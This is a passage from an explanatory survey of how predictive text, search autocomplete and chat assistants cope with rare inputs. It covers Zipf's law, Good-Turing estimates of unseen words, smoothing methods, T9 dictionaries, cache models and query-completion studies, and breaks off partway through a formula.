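# Rare inputs in predictive text and language assistants: coverage and failure detection

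## How these systems predict, and what a long tail of inputs is

Predictive text is software that guesses what a person is about to write and offers it as a suggestion. A phone keyboard suggests words, a search box suggests whole queries, and an email program suggests the rest of a sentence. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT work on the same principle, but they reply to a message instead of continuing it. All of these systems learn from existing text, so they do best on what people write often. They do worse on surnames, dialect words, last week's news and questions nobody has asked before. Each such input is rare, but there are so many different ones that together they make up a sizeable share of use. Engineers call these inputs the long tail. They raise the problems of how to cover more of the tail and how to notice when a system fails on the rest.

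### Prediction as probability

These systems predict text with a language model, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define as a model that assigns a probability to each possible next word. They write this probability as P(w | h), the probability of a word w given the history h. After "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", the word "blue" should get a fairly high probability and "refrigerator" a probability close to zero.

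Multiplying such probabilities gives the probability of a whole sentence. Jurafsky and Martin take an example from the Berkeley Restaurant Project, a 1990s dialogue system that answered questions about restaurants. In its 9,332 recorded sentences, the word "i" occurs 2,533 times and "want" follows it 827 times, so the probability of "want" after "i" is 827/2,533, or 0.33. "I" opens a sentence with probability 0.25, "english" follows "want" with probability 0.0011, "food" follows "english" with probability 0.5, and "food" ends the sentence with probability 0.68. The product, about 0.00003, is the probability of "I want English food". This simple model uses only the previous word to predict the next. Later models use far more context. Context means everything available to the system when it predicts, including the text so far, earlier messages, the time, the place and the user's history.

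The four products differ mostly in what they predict and how much context they have. Gboard is Google's phone keyboard, and the uses of its language model include typo correction, word completion, next-word prediction and longer in-line suggestions, according to *Neural Search Space in Gboard Decoder* (2024). *Two Models are Better than One* (2022) describes a next-word model extracted from the app. The model outputs 9,502 probabilities, one for each entry in its dictionary. Every word outside the dictionary becomes the same "unknown" entry before the model processes it.

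Search completion predicts a whole query from its first few letters, in the simplest case by ranking past queries by how often people typed them. *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes a system for email that uses the subject line, the previous message, the date and time, and the writer's locale as well as the typed text, so it can suggest "Good morning" at the right hour and the spelling "behaviour" to a British user. Its English vocabulary contains the 50,000 most frequent words, and the engineers replaced infrequent words, personal names and phone numbers with placeholders.

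A chat assistant runs on a large language model. Jurafsky and Martin point out that developers build such a model just by training it to predict words. In practice the model predicts pieces of words, so it can spell out a word that never appeared in its training text. Its long tail of inputs consists more of rare facts and unusual requests than of missing words.

### How long the tail is

The size of the tail depends on whether one counts word occurrences or distinct words. "The cat saw the dog" has five occurrences but four distinct words, because "the" appears twice. In a book, the difference is much larger. Course slides in the University of Toronto's *Corpora and Smoothing* (2026) report that in Mark Twain's *Tom Sawyer*, "the" occurs 3,332 times, while 3,993 words occur exactly once. Those 3,993 words are about half of the book's distinct words, and together they make up more of the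 text than "the" does. A model that learned from the book would have only one example of each.

New words keep appearing as a collection of text grows, but more slowly. Shakespeare's works contain 31,000 distinct words in 884,000 words of text, and COCA, a collection of 440 million words of American English, contains about two million, according to slides from Wellesley College.

The usual description of this pattern is Zipf's law, named after George Kingsley Zipf, who ranked words by frequency in the 1920s. Jean-Baptiste Estoup may have noticed it before him, according to *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's Laws*. *Unzipping Zipf's law* (Lestrade, 2017) gives the law as frequency = C / rank, where C depends on the text. By this formula, the second most common word is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and the ten-thousandth is one ten-thousandth as frequent.

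Suppose a language has one million distinct words and follows the law exactly. The shares of all the words add up to 1, so C equals 1 divided by the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000. That sum is about 14.39, so the most common word makes up about 7% of all occurrences. To find the combined share of the top k words, stop the sum at 1/k and divide by 14.39. For large k, the sum up to 1/k is close to ln k + 0.577. The table compares the results with a real text, the Sherlock Holmes stories that Jayalath, Landau and Parker Jones (2025) used in *Unlocking Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, their work on reading words from brain recordings.

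| Most frequent words on the list | Share of occurrences, Zipf's law with one million words | Share of occurrences, Sherlock Holmes text |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 31% | 48% |
| 250 | 42% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 52% | 82% |
| 20,000 | 73% | – |
| 64,000 | 81% | – |
| 128,000 | 86% | – |
| 237,000 | 90% | – |

Keyboards fall in the lower rows. *Handling Compounding in Mobile Keyboard Input* (2022) gives a vocabulary of 64,000 to 128,000 words for a typical keyboard model. Under the idealised law, a list of 64,000 words contains 6% of the distinct words and covers 81% of what people type. Coverage grows roughly with the logarithm of the list's length, so each doubling adds the same 4.8 percentage points but requires twice as many new words as the previous one.

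Short word lists cover more of the Holmes text than the formula predicts, partly because a few volumes by one author contain far fewer than a million distinct words. But cutting the formula's vocabulary to 20,000 words raises its predicted coverage to only 58% for 250 words and 71% for 1,000, well below the measured 68% and 82%, so the text's word frequencies must also depart from the 1/rank shape.

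Other evidence also shows that the law is only approximate. Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, fitted three versions of it to more than 30,000 books, and the best version passed a statistical test on somewhat over 40% of them. The departure that matters most for a keyboard is among rare words, whose frequency in large collections falls much faster than 1/rank. Williams, Bagrow and colleagues (2014), in *Text mixing shapes the anatomy of rank-frequency distributions*, attribute this faster decline to the mixing of many texts, and found support for this in ebooks in ten languages. If they are right, it should also appear in a keyboard's training data, which mixes the writing of a great many people.

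As a result, the lower half of the table understates coverage, possibly by a lot. For example, if frequency fell as 1/rank up to rank 20,000 and as 1/rank² after that, the top 20,000 words would cover 91% of occurrences instead of 73%, and the top 64,000 would cover 97%.

Even 97% coverage of single words leaves many messages only partly covered. If each word independently has a 97% chance of being on the list, 26% of ten-word messages will contain a word that the keyboard lacks. The true figure is probably lower, because rare words tend to cluster. Sequences of words have longer tails than single words. The restaurant system had a vocabulary of 1,446 words, which allows about two million ordered pairs. Jurafsky and Martin print the counts for eight related words, and half of the 64 possible pairs never occurred, even though the words were chosen because they go together. They write that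 even the entire web is too small to give good counts for whole sentences. Estimating the "missing mass", the probability to set aside for everything that has not yet appeared, is a separate statistical problem.

Lengthening the list also causes problems. Keyboard models run on the phone, which limits their size; *Federated Learning Of Out-Of-Vocabulary Words* (2019) puts the limit at a couple of hundred thousand words per language. The least common entries in any large collection also include many typos. *Handling Compounding in Mobile Keyboard Input* gives the example of "reffered", which the keyboard might suggest if it were on the list, annoying people who rely on the keyboard for spelling. Developers therefore curate the vocabulary by hand. When Jayalath and colleagues enlarged the vocabulary in their brain-recording work, accuracy fell even on the 50 most frequent words, which had been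 on the list all along. The effect may be small for keyboards, which get a much cleaner signal than a brain scanner, but every added word is another that the model could confuse with the right one.

### Three causes of failure

Some failures happen because the input is new to the system. A user types a friend's unusual surname correctly, and the keyboard changes it to a dictionary word. *Federated Learning Of Out-Of-Vocabulary Words* calls this the most annoying consequence of a word missing from the vocabulary. The keyboard also cannot suggest the word, and the user cannot enter it by sliding a finger across the keys.

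In other cases every word is familiar, but the context does not settle what the user wants. Someone writes "See you on" in an email, and the right next word is "Tuesday" or "Thursday" depending on a phone call the program has no access to. More training data would not help, because a model that exactly matched how often people write each weekday would still be wrong most of the time. The useful responses are to offer several options, ask the user, or offer nothing.

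Systems also fail because usage or the world has changed since training. For example, a month after an election, a user asks a chat assistant who the prime minister is and gets the name of the previous one. The training data contained the question thousands of times, with an answer that was correct then.

The causes overlap in practice. The name of a new product is missing from the dictionary because the world changed, and a short query such as "mercury" may be ambiguous only until a news event makes one meaning far more likely. Distinguishing the causes is still useful because they differ in how a program can detect them. A program can detect a missing word by looking it up. An ambiguous request looks like any other, though the model may spread its probability over many continuations. Nothing in the question about the prime minister shows that the model's answer is out of date, and the model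 may well give that answer a high probability.

### When use departs from the training data

Distribution shift is any difference between the inputs or correct outputs in use and those in the training or test data. Here, x is an input, y is its correct output, p denotes probabilities in the training data, and q denotes probabilities in use.

The inputs alone may change, which is usually called covariate shift. In December people write more emails about holidays, but the right way to finish any given sentence stays the same. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) write this as q(x, y) = q(x) p(y | x) in *Failing Loudly*.

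The correct outputs can change in two ways. In label shift, their proportions change but the distribution of inputs for each output does not, so q(x, y) = q(y) p(x | y). For example, a product recall may triple the number of customers who want a refund, while those customers word their requests as before. In what many researchers call concept drift, the correct output for the same input changes, so q(y | x) differs from p(y | x). For example, the answer to "Who is the prime minister?" may change after an election.

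The mix of groups can also shift, even if nothing changes within any group. For example, a keyboard might err on 4% of words from speakers of the standard language and 20% of words from speakers of a dialect (the numbers are invented). If dialect speakers account for 5% of use, the overall error rate is 4.8%. If their share grows to 30%, the rate rises to 8.8%, though no user sees any difference. A low average, like the 4.8% here, can also hide a group for whom the product works badly.

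Rabanser and colleagues tested ways to detect shift by comparing training data with new, unlabelled inputs. This comparison checks for a difference between p(x) and q(x). It can detect the holiday emails, and a new mix of groups if the groups write differently, but not a change in the correct answer to the same input. They note that distributions shift constantly and often harmlessly, so a detected shift is not necessarily a problem. To judge the harm, they propose getting correct labels for the inputs that look most typical of the new data and checking the model's accuracy on them. Their main experiments used images of digits and objects, which have correct labels. An email has no single correct continuation, so this check is harder to do on text.

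### Coverage, answer rate and silence

"Coverage" has two meanings in this literature. It can mean the share of actual inputs that a system has the vocabulary, data or knowledge to handle, as in the table above. It can also mean the share of occasions on which the system gives any output, for which "answer rate" is a clearer name.

Chen and colleagues use "coverage" in the second sense, to mean how often the system makes a suggestion. Smart Compose scores its best suggestion by the log probability the model gives it, adjusted for length, and shows the suggestion only if the score passes a threshold. The engineers set that threshold to reach a target coverage. When they compared models, they first gave each its own threshold so that all made suggestions equally often, because a model that makes suggestions only in easy cases will look more accurate than one that also makes them in hard cases.

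Answer rate and coverage can change independently. A keyboard that always shows three suggestions has an answer rate of 100%, regardless of its vocabulary. Raising the threshold in an email program lowers the answer rate but doesn't change coverage.

A high answer rate with incomplete coverage produces silent failures, which are wrong or useless outputs that raise no error signal. Rabanser and colleagues contrast this with ordinary software, where a function that receives the wrong type of input often triggers an error. A language model that meets a word outside its dictionary still produces a list of probabilities that add up to 1, with some word ranked highest. A threshold catches only mistakes with low scores. Users seldom signal these errors either. They ignore a bad suggestion and keep typing, or they believe a chat assistant's wrong answer.

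Counts of silent failures are scarce. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classed 19 of 36 publicly documented AI incidents, or 53%, as silent. All five incidents caused by faulty evaluation were silent, and their median time to detection was 30 days, compared with 3 days for the whole set. The sample is small and limited to incidents with documented harm, which excludes nearly everything that goes wrong on a keyboard. It also includes only failures that somebody found, so it probably understates the silent share. The main reason to think most predictive text failures are silent is that these systems produce output for almost any input, and nothing in that output marks it as wrong.

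## 1953 to the 2000s: word counts, dictionaries and the probability of unseen words

Until the 2000s, most language models were tables of counts of n-grams, which are sequences of n words. An n-gram model predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it. The Berkeley restaurant model used pairs, or bigrams. The most common models used triples, or trigrams, and estimated the probability of "Tuesday" after "party on" from counts in the same way.

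Goodman (2001), in *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, uses the phrase "party on Tuesday" to show what goes wrong when a model estimates probabilities from raw counts. Suppose "party on" occurs 20 times in the training text and "party on Tuesday" never does. The model estimates the probability of "Tuesday" after "party on" as 0/20. Because it multiplies word probabilities to get the probability of a sentence, every sentence containing this ordinary phrase also gets a probability of zero. A speech recogniser with such a model can never output "Tuesday" after "party on", however clearly someone says it. Chance occurrences cause the opposite error. If the text contains "party on Stan Chen's birthday" once, the model gives "Stan" a 1 in 20 chance of following "party on", which is far too high.

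The remedy is to move some probability from sequences that appear in the training text to sequences that don't, which requires an estimate of how much to move.

### Estimating the chance of something new

While breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher during the Second World War, Alan Turing found a way to estimate the probability of unseen items. For part of each Enigma key, an operator picked a three-letter sequence from a book that listed all of them in random order. According to McAllester and Schapire's *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, operators tended to pick entries that others had already used, such as the one at the top of a page where the binding had creased. Turing wanted to know how likely it was that the current entry had come up before. His colleague I. J. Good published the method in 1953, with credit to Turing, in *The Population Frequencies of Species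 and the Estimation of Population Parameters*.

The quantity to estimate is the missing mass. Take a sample of N words, remove one, and check whether it occurs anywhere among the other N − 1. If it does not, it would have been new to someone who had read only those. Put it back and do the same with every other word in turn. The removed word is new exactly when it occurs once in the full sample. If n₁ words occur exactly once, then n₁ of the N removals produce a new word, and

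missing mass ≈ n₁ / N.

*Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) also describes the estimate as an average over trials that each leave out one item. Each trial uses N − 1 words instead of N, which makes the estimate slightly too high on average, but McAllester and Schapire prove that the bias is at most 1/N.

Suppose a user types 10,000 words, and 700 of them occur only once. The estimated missing mass is 700/10,000, or 7%, and the estimate has a bias of at most 0.01 percentage points. A keyboard that took its word list from this sample would lack about one in fourteen of the words the user typed next.

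Good analysed a sample of 43,989 words from American newspapers. It contained 6,001 distinct words, 2,976 of which occurred only once. He calculated that a foreigner who learned all 6,001 would then meet an unfamiliar word about 6.7% of the time. Skipping the words that occurred once would roughly halve the number to learn and raise that rate to about 11.6%. The method works for anything that people can count, and Good also applied it to the first six moves of 385 chess games, which included 174 different openings. A player who learned them all could expect to recognise about 67% of openings in future games.

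A single sample may be unrepresentative by chance, so the estimate needs a margin of error. McAllester and Schapire proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the missing mass is no greater than

n₁/N + (2√2 + √3) × √(ln(3/δ)/N).

For 10,000 words and 95% confidence, the second term is about 9 percentage points, so the 7% estimate guarantees only that the missing mass is below about 16%. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 850,000 words. The guarantee is this loose because it holds for any distribution of words. Typical errors are much smaller. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case expected squared error between 0.608/N and 0.618/N, which corresponds to an error of about 0.8 percentage points for 10,000 words.

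Such an error matters little when the missing mass is 7% but a great deal when it is 0.1%. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that no estimator's relative error shrinks to zero for every distribution, even with unlimited data. Estimation works better for long-tailed distributions, so the method suits language, whose word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law.

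The estimate gives the total probability of the missing items but does not identify them, so an engineer can learn that a word list is too short but not which words to add. It also does not give the number of missing items. A missing mass of 7% could be spread over a thousand words or a million. Good mostly avoided estimating this number. He did estimate the total number of chess openings at 1,132, but warned that his sample was too small to rely on.

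The method also assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the sample. A sample of office email gives no estimate for teenagers' text messages, or for office email after the company renames its products. Even within one source, the mathematics requires independent draws, but someone who mentions an unusual surname in an email often repeats it. If the name occurs four times in that email and nowhere else, removing one occurrence leaves three, so the method counts the name as known. Yet it would be new to a keyboard trained on everyone else's messages. For a new user, then, n₁/N will probably be too low. Leaving out all of one user's messages at a time would be a fairer test.

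Despite these limits, *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) calls Good-Turing arguably the most popular estimator of the missing mass. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) uses the same share of singletons, or items seen exactly once, in a bound on false statements by language models.

### Sharing out the reserved probability

Methods that move probability to unseen sequences are called smoothing. Katz smoothing, which dates from 1987, uses Good's results to reduce the counts of rare sequences. If n_r is the number of different sequences that occur r times, a sequence that occurred r times gets the reduced count

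r* = (r + 1) × n_(r+1) / n_r.

In Good's newspaper sample, a word that occurred once gets a count of about 0.73. If the same discount applied to "party on Stan", the probability of "Stan" after "party on" would fall from 1/20, or 5%, to 3.65%. The other 1.35 percentage points would go to words that never followed "party on".

Katz smoothing distributes this reserve by "backing off" to a shorter context. For a word that never followed "party on", the model uses the word's smoothed probability after "on" alone. If the word never followed "on" either, the model uses the word's overall frequency. It then scales these probabilities so that the probabilities of all words that could follow "party on" add up to 1.

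A word's overall frequency can be a bad guide to how likely it is in a new context, as Goodman shows with "Francisco". The word is fairly common in news text, but almost always follows "San". A Katz model would still give it a fairly high probability after "on". Kneser-Ney smoothing, a method from the mid-1990s, instead counts how many different words have come before each word. "Tuesday" follows many different words, so it is a much better candidate for a new context than "Francisco". The method also uses a simpler discount, subtracting the same amount D from every count.

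For example, with invented numbers, suppose "on" occurs 100 times in the training text, followed by 20 different words, and D is 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 from each of the 20 counts frees 10 of the 100 occurrences, so the reserve is 10%. For simplicity, suppose also that "Francisco" and "Tuesday" are the only words in the vocabulary that never followed "on", and that Katz smoothing has the same 10% to distribute.

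| Word | Occurrences | Different words before it | Probability after "on", Katz | Probability after "on", Kneser-Ney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Francisco | 300 | 2 | 6% | 0.4% |
| Tuesday | 200 | 48 | 4% | 9.6% |

Goodman compared the methods on business news, with training sets from 100,000 to 284 million words. In every comparison, the best method was a version of Kneser-Ney that mixes in the shorter context for every word, including words that have followed the longer one. Katz smoothing worked best with trigrams and got worse with longer sequences, because more of those occur only once and backoff handles single occurrences badly. Kneser-Ney kept improving up to sequences of five to seven words.

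Grouping similar words also helped. If the text contains "party on Wednesday" and "party on Friday", a model can learn that weekdays follow "party on" and give "Tuesday" some probability too. The gain was about twice as large with the smallest training set as with the largest, as expected for a method that compensates for scarce data. An early neural network by Bengio and colleagues did something similar by representing each word as 30 learned numbers. On the same data, it predicted about as well as the best count-based model Goodman could build using the same preceding words.

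Goodman doubted that much of this work on smoothing would reach products. Engineers usually deleted rare sequences from their models to save memory and time, and once they had deleted enough, the choice of smoothing method made no difference. Smoothing also cannot add words to the vocabulary. It can give the unseen phrase "party on Tuesday" a probability because "Tuesday" is already in the vocabulary. Goodman's own models had a fixed vocabulary of 58,546 words, and no smoothing method could make them suggest a surname outside it.

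### Dictionaries on the phone keypad

Missing words were a more obvious problem on mobile phones, where each number key stood for three or four letters. With the older "multi-tap" method, users pressed a key up to four times to choose a letter. T9, which the Seattle company Tegic released in 1997, needed one press per letter. It looked up the key sequence in a dictionary and listed the matching words, most frequent first. By 2010 it was on more than four billion devices.

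In T9, the keys 3-6-7-3 could produce "Ford", "dose" or "fore", and the user pressed a "Next" key to move through the list. If the surname "Dorf", which uses the same keys, was not in the dictionary, a user trying to type it would see "Ford" and never reach the right name by pressing "Next". T9 gave no sign of the error because the keys matched real words, so a user who was not watching the screen might send the message with "Ford" in place of "Dorf".

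A user who noticed could spell out the name with multi-tap, and T9 would store it in a database of the user's own words and suggest it the next time like any other word. T9 also moved words up the list as the user chose them, so someone who often wrote "fore" would stop seeing "Ford" first. These personal dictionaries added words that the manufacturer had missed, but only after the user had noticed that a word was missing and spelled it out.

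Some phones permanently kept the words users added, and others kept them only for the session. Motorola's rival system, iTap, deleted the oldest stored word when memory ran out, so a name that someone typed once a year could disappear between uses.

LetterWise, which Eatoni Ergonomics released in 2000, worked without a word list. It predicted each letter from the letters before it. To write "sirs", the user pressed the 7 key and got "s", the likeliest first letter on that key. Pressing 4 and then "Next" gave "i", and the last two letters took one press each. The word took five presses, compared with fourteen and a pause with multi-tap. Because the method stored the likelihood of letter sequences, the user could enter any name, though an unusual spelling took more presses. However, the user had to check the screen after every letter. Few mobile phone makers adopted LetterWise, but it was used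 on cordless home phones, which had less memory.

### Raising the probability of recent words

A personal dictionary makes a word available, but a language model may still consider it unlikely. Cache models, which researchers proposed for speech recognition around 1990, use the fact that people tend to repeat words. Someone who dictates a letter about elephants will say "elephant" many times, although the word is rare in English as a whole. A cache model keeps a second set of counts from the recent text and combines the two estimates:

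P(word) = λ × P(word in general) + (1 − λ) × P(word in recent text),

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose "elephant" has a general probability of 0.00001 and makes up 3 of the last 300 words, or 0.01. With λ at 0.9, its new probability is 0.000009 + 0.001, about a hundred times what it was. On the first mention the cache is no help, since the word is not yet in it.

An IBM speech group reported that a form of cache reduced word errors by 24% once users had dictated the first few hundred words of a document. Goodman found that caches improved the model's probabilities more than any other technique when training data was small or medium-sized, but he could not reduce word errors when the cache contained the recogniser's own output. If the recogniser transcribes "elephant" as "tell a plan", the cache makes "tell a plan" more likely the next time. Goodman warns that mistakes become "locked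 in" unless users correct them after every sentence. Many users would not do this, so products often came with the cache turned off.

Typed text is a cleaner source because users see what they enter. But a keyboard can still reinforce its own errors if it learns from corrections that users didn't notice. If it changes "Dorf" to "Ford" and the user misses the change, the model gets another example of "Ford".

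### What the averages leave out

To compare models, researchers mostly used perplexity. It is the geometric mean of 1/P over the words of a test text, where P is the probability that the model gave each word:

perplexity = (1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/P_N)^(1/N).

A model that always gives 100 words an equal chance has a perplexity of 100. Lower perplexity is better. If a model gives even one word in the test text a probability of zero, its perplexity is infinite, which is another reason to use smoothing.

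For text entry, a more direct measure is keystroke savings, the percentage of key presses that prediction saves:

100 × (1 − presses with prediction / presses without it).

A user who types "tom" and accepts "tomorrow" with one more press makes four presses instead of eight, a saving of 50%. In a test on English words, LetterWise required 1.15 presses per character, compared with about 2.03 for multi-tap, a saving of 43%.

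Both measures average over word occurrences, so common words dominate them. Suppose common words make up 95% of a test text and rare words the other 5%, and the model gives each common word a probability of 0.01 and each rare word one in a million. The perplexity is 158. A new version of the model raises the probability of each common word to 0.0125 and halves the probability of each rare word. Perplexity falls by 16%, to 133, although the model has become worse at predicting every rare word.

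Keystroke savings can hide poor prediction of rare words more completely than perplexity does. Perplexity is higher when a model gives a rare word a probability of one in a million rather than one in a thousand, but the keystroke saving on that word is zero in both cases if the system never suggests it. If 95% of words are common, all words are equally long, and prediction saves 40% of key presses on common words and none on rare ones, the overall saving is 38%. Raising the saving on common words to 45% brings the total to about 43%, although anyone typing a rare name still has to press every key.

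Gains in average prediction scores were also larger than the benefit to users. Goodman's combination of techniques reduced perplexity by 38% on text without punctuation, compared with a Katz trigram model, but it reduced word errors by 8.9% in his speech recognition test.

Perplexity calculations may exclude words missing from a model's vocabulary, as Goodman's did. He compared models with the same vocabulary, so the exclusion did not favour any of them. When vocabularies differ, it can favour the model with the smaller one. Removing a hard-to-predict surname from the vocabulary also removes it from the calculation, so perplexity can improve while coverage falls.

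## From 2011: completing searches and emails from logs

Search engines, unlike the phones that ran T9, can record what all their users type, so the simplest way to complete a query is to find one that somebody has already entered. This works well for popular queries but fails completely for new ones. Engineers have since added suggestions based on pieces of old queries and the user's recent searches, and they increasingly use language models to generate suggestions. Email suggestions changed similarly, from a fixed list of replies to sentences that a model generates as the user types.

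### Looking up past queries

Bar-Yossef and Kraus (2011), in *Context-Sensitive Query Auto-Completion*, describe the standard method, which they call most-popular completion. The search engine stores its most frequent past queries with a count for each. When someone types "am", it lists the most frequent stored queries that begin with those letters. At the time, Bing's top suggestions for "am" were "amazon" and "american express". The method is meant to suggest the matching query q with the highest P(q), the probability that the next query is q, and it estimates P(q) as q's share of past searches.

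Search engines often keep the queries in a prefix tree so that they can respond between keystrokes. Each branch adds one character, so following "a" and then "m" leads to all the queries that begin with "am".

Very short prefixes are hard to complete because so many queries share them. Someone looking for "american presidents" on Bing had to type 14 characters before it became the top suggestion. Bar-Yossef and Kraus measured how well systems completed queries with mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of a score that is 1 if the query the user wanted is first on the list, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third and 0 if it is missing. On a log of AOL searches, most-popular completion had an MRR of 0.187 after a single letter, with more weight given to letters that had many possible completions.

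The user's previous search can help complete the current one. Bar-Yossef and Kraus estimated that 89% of pairs of consecutive queries had never occurred before, so counting which query tends to follow which does not work well. They instead ranked the stored completions by their similarity to the previous search. Because related queries often share no words, Bar-Yossef and Kraus expanded each query with Google's suggestions for it, then with the suggestions for those suggestions, and compared the resulting collections of words. When someone who had just searched for "neptune" typed "u", this method put "uranus" first, while most-popular completion put "ups" first.

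Ranking by similarity almost always failed when the previous search was unrelated to the next one. The final version weighted similarity and popularity equally and had an MRR of 0.246.

Context of this kind reorders the stored queries but does not add any. This limit could not show up in the test, because Bar-Yossef and Kraus chose all the test queries from the 55,422 in their database. In real use, if no stored query begins with the typed letters, the list is empty. Someone who types "what to cook with chicken and broccoli and" gets no suggestions unless enough people have already typed those eight words, even though the log contains many foods that could come next.

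### Reusing the ends of queries

Mitra and Craswell (2015), in *Query Auto-Completion for Rare Prefixes*, filled these empty lists with endings from other queries. They took every possible ending from every query in the log, so "bank of america" gave "america", "of america" and "bank of america". They then counted the endings and kept the 10,000 or 100,000 most frequent.

When a user types "cheap flights fro", the system takes the last word or part of a word, "fro", and finds popular endings that begin with it. It attaches one of these, "from seattle", to the rest of the prefix to get "cheap flights from seattle", even if nobody has searched for that before. The system then ranks the new candidates together with any past queries that match the whole prefix. Mitra and Craswell trained the ranking model on which query each user went on to submit. Its inputs include how often the word sequences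 in a candidate occur in the log and a neural network's estimate of how well the ending fits the beginning.

On the AOL log, the best version raised MRR from 0.1446 to 0.2453. The table gives the results by how common the prefix was.

| Prefix | Share of test prefixes | MRR, most-popular completion | MRR with popular endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the 100,000 most common | 27% | 0.28 | 0.29 |
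| Less common | 24% | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| New | 49% | 0.00 | 0.18 |

Nearly nine-tenths of the overall gain came from the new prefixes. Real users would probably benefit less than this suggests. Mitra and Craswell cut each test query at every point after its first complete word and weighted all the prefixes equally, so long queries supplied many long, unusual prefixes. A user who accepts a suggestion early never types the longer ones.

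Using 100,000 endings instead of 10,000 raised MRR only from 0.2339 to 0.2453. Keyboard engineers get the same diminishing returns from longer word lists. The method needs a popular ending that starts with the right letters, so it cannot complete a rare surname at the end of a query.

Some of the combinations make no sense. The neural network on its own ranked "cheapest flights from seattle to airport" seventh on one list. Mitra and Craswell did not measure how often the system produced such suggestions, and MRR does not penalise them. A list of eight nonsensical suggestions scores zero, the same as an empty list, although the user has to read the suggestions.

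### Testing on later searches

Cutting up finished queries also misses much of what people do at a search box. In *AmazonQAC*, Everaert, Patki and colleagues (2024) released 395 million searches from Amazon's US logs for September 2023, with the sequence of prefixes each shopper typed. In nearly 38% of these sequences, the shopper went back and changed something, usually to correct a misspelling. In 13% of searches, the final search term did not begin with what the shopper had typed, as when someone types "ipad ca" and chooses "case for ipad".

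The test set was 20,000 searches from the first two weeks of October. The September data contained 88% of its distinct prefixes and 74% of its distinct search terms, but only 59% of the combinations of the two. For example, many shoppers may have typed "tup" in September, and many may have searched for "tupelo honey", without any of them getting to "tupelo honey" from "tup".

Everaert and colleagues counted a success when the exact search term was among a system's ten suggestions.

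| System | Success without earlier searches | Success with earlier searches from the session |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix tree | 25.3% | – |
| Prefix tree, with search by meaning to fill short lists | 28.9% | – |
| General language model, given three examples | 21.2% | 24.0% |
| Language model fine-tuned on Amazon searches | 32.3% | 37.0% |

The prefix tree was built from the September combinations, so it could not suggest the 41% of test combinations that were new. It also failed on about another 34% that it did contain, because at least ten more popular terms began with the same letters. Missing data therefore explains only a little over half of its failures. A larger log would do little to fix the rest, which are due to ambiguity.

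The general language model gave ten suggestions for every prefix, but it did worse than the prefix tree. It did much better after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task. The fine-tuned model has seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on about 200 million pairs of prefixes and search terms. It did better than the prefix tree overall, but on prefixes of up to five letters it succeeded 13% of the time, compared with 16% for a list of popular terms. Everaert and colleagues think it did worse than the list on these short prefixes because it has no direct information about which terms are popular.

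They also estimated the best score that any system could reach. They first took the 43.2% of test searches with no other search in the previous hour. For these, they assumed that nothing distinguishes one shopper who types "i" from another, so the best possible list contains the ten terms that turned out to be most popular during the test period. Such a list includes the right term 30.1% of the time. For the other 56.8%, they assumed that the earlier search makes a perfect prediction possible. The ceiling is therefore

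0.432 × 30.1% + 0.568 × 100% = 69.8%.

Neither assumption is convincing. In the paper's error analysis, a basic popularity list succeeds on 34% of searches without recent context, and the fine-tuned model on 32%. If these are the same searches, 30.1% can't be the upper limit. Amazon may also know a shopper's location and past purchases, which could distinguish two people who both type "i".

The assumption of perfect prediction has a larger effect. If the fine-tuned model succeeds on 32% of searches without recent context and 37.0% of all searches, it succeeds on about 41% of those with recent context. The ceiling assumes that 100% of these could succeed, but someone who has just searched for a tent may next want a stove, a sleeping bag or a birthday card, and ten suggestions will not always include the right one. If the real limit for these searches were 60%, the overall ceiling would be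 47%, and the best system would have reached nearly four-fifths of what is possible, compared with Everaert and colleagues' estimate of about half.

The rarest searches are missing from all these results. To protect privacy, Everaert and colleagues kept only terms that shoppers had searched for in at least four different sessions. They also used a language model to remove terms that looked personal or inappropriate. The overlap figures therefore understate how many searches in real traffic are unfamiliar. The four-session minimum also removes terms that occurred only once, which the Good-Turing method uses to estimate the missing mass.

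Suggestions also bias the log. If "sink rack" is on the list, some shoppers will choose it instead of typing the longer phrase they had in mind, and this is logged as further evidence that people want "sink rack". A rare term that is never suggested gets no such boost. Rajan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Prefixes to Mitigate Bias in Real-Time Neural Query Autocomplete*, tried to reduce this bias by adding complete queries from sessions without autocomplete and cutting them into prefixes. Everaert and colleagues had criticised such artificial prefixes, but here the queries themselves were typed without the influence of suggestions. In a live test, Rajan and colleagues improved MRR by just over 1% compared with the existing system. They had also replaced a linear ranking model with a neural network, so it is unclear how much the new data contributed.

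### Combining lookup with generation

A language model can continue any prefix, but it may take too long to do so. Yadav, Sen and colleagues (2021), in *Session-aware query auto-completion using extreme multi-label ranking*, noted that models that generate completions from a user's session often cannot keep up with every keystroke. Mehta, Abhishek and colleagues (2026), in *DocQAC*, found that language models were still much slower than a prefix tree at completing searches within a document. The prefix tree took about 10 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, while two language models with about three billion parameters took between half a second and 1.3 seconds on a graphics processor.

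Mehta and colleagues found that for queries people had already made in the same document, a prefix tree of that document's past queries had the highest MRR, 0.738. For new queries, the prefix trees did worst and the larger language models did best, but those models' MRR was only about 0.40 in familiar documents and 0.46 in new ones.

They then used a prefix tree to guide a smaller language model. The model builds a suggestion one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word, and it gives each possible next token a score. If a token would not continue any query in the tree, the system subtracts a penalty from its score:

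penalty = b × e^(−α × length) × e^(−β × rank).

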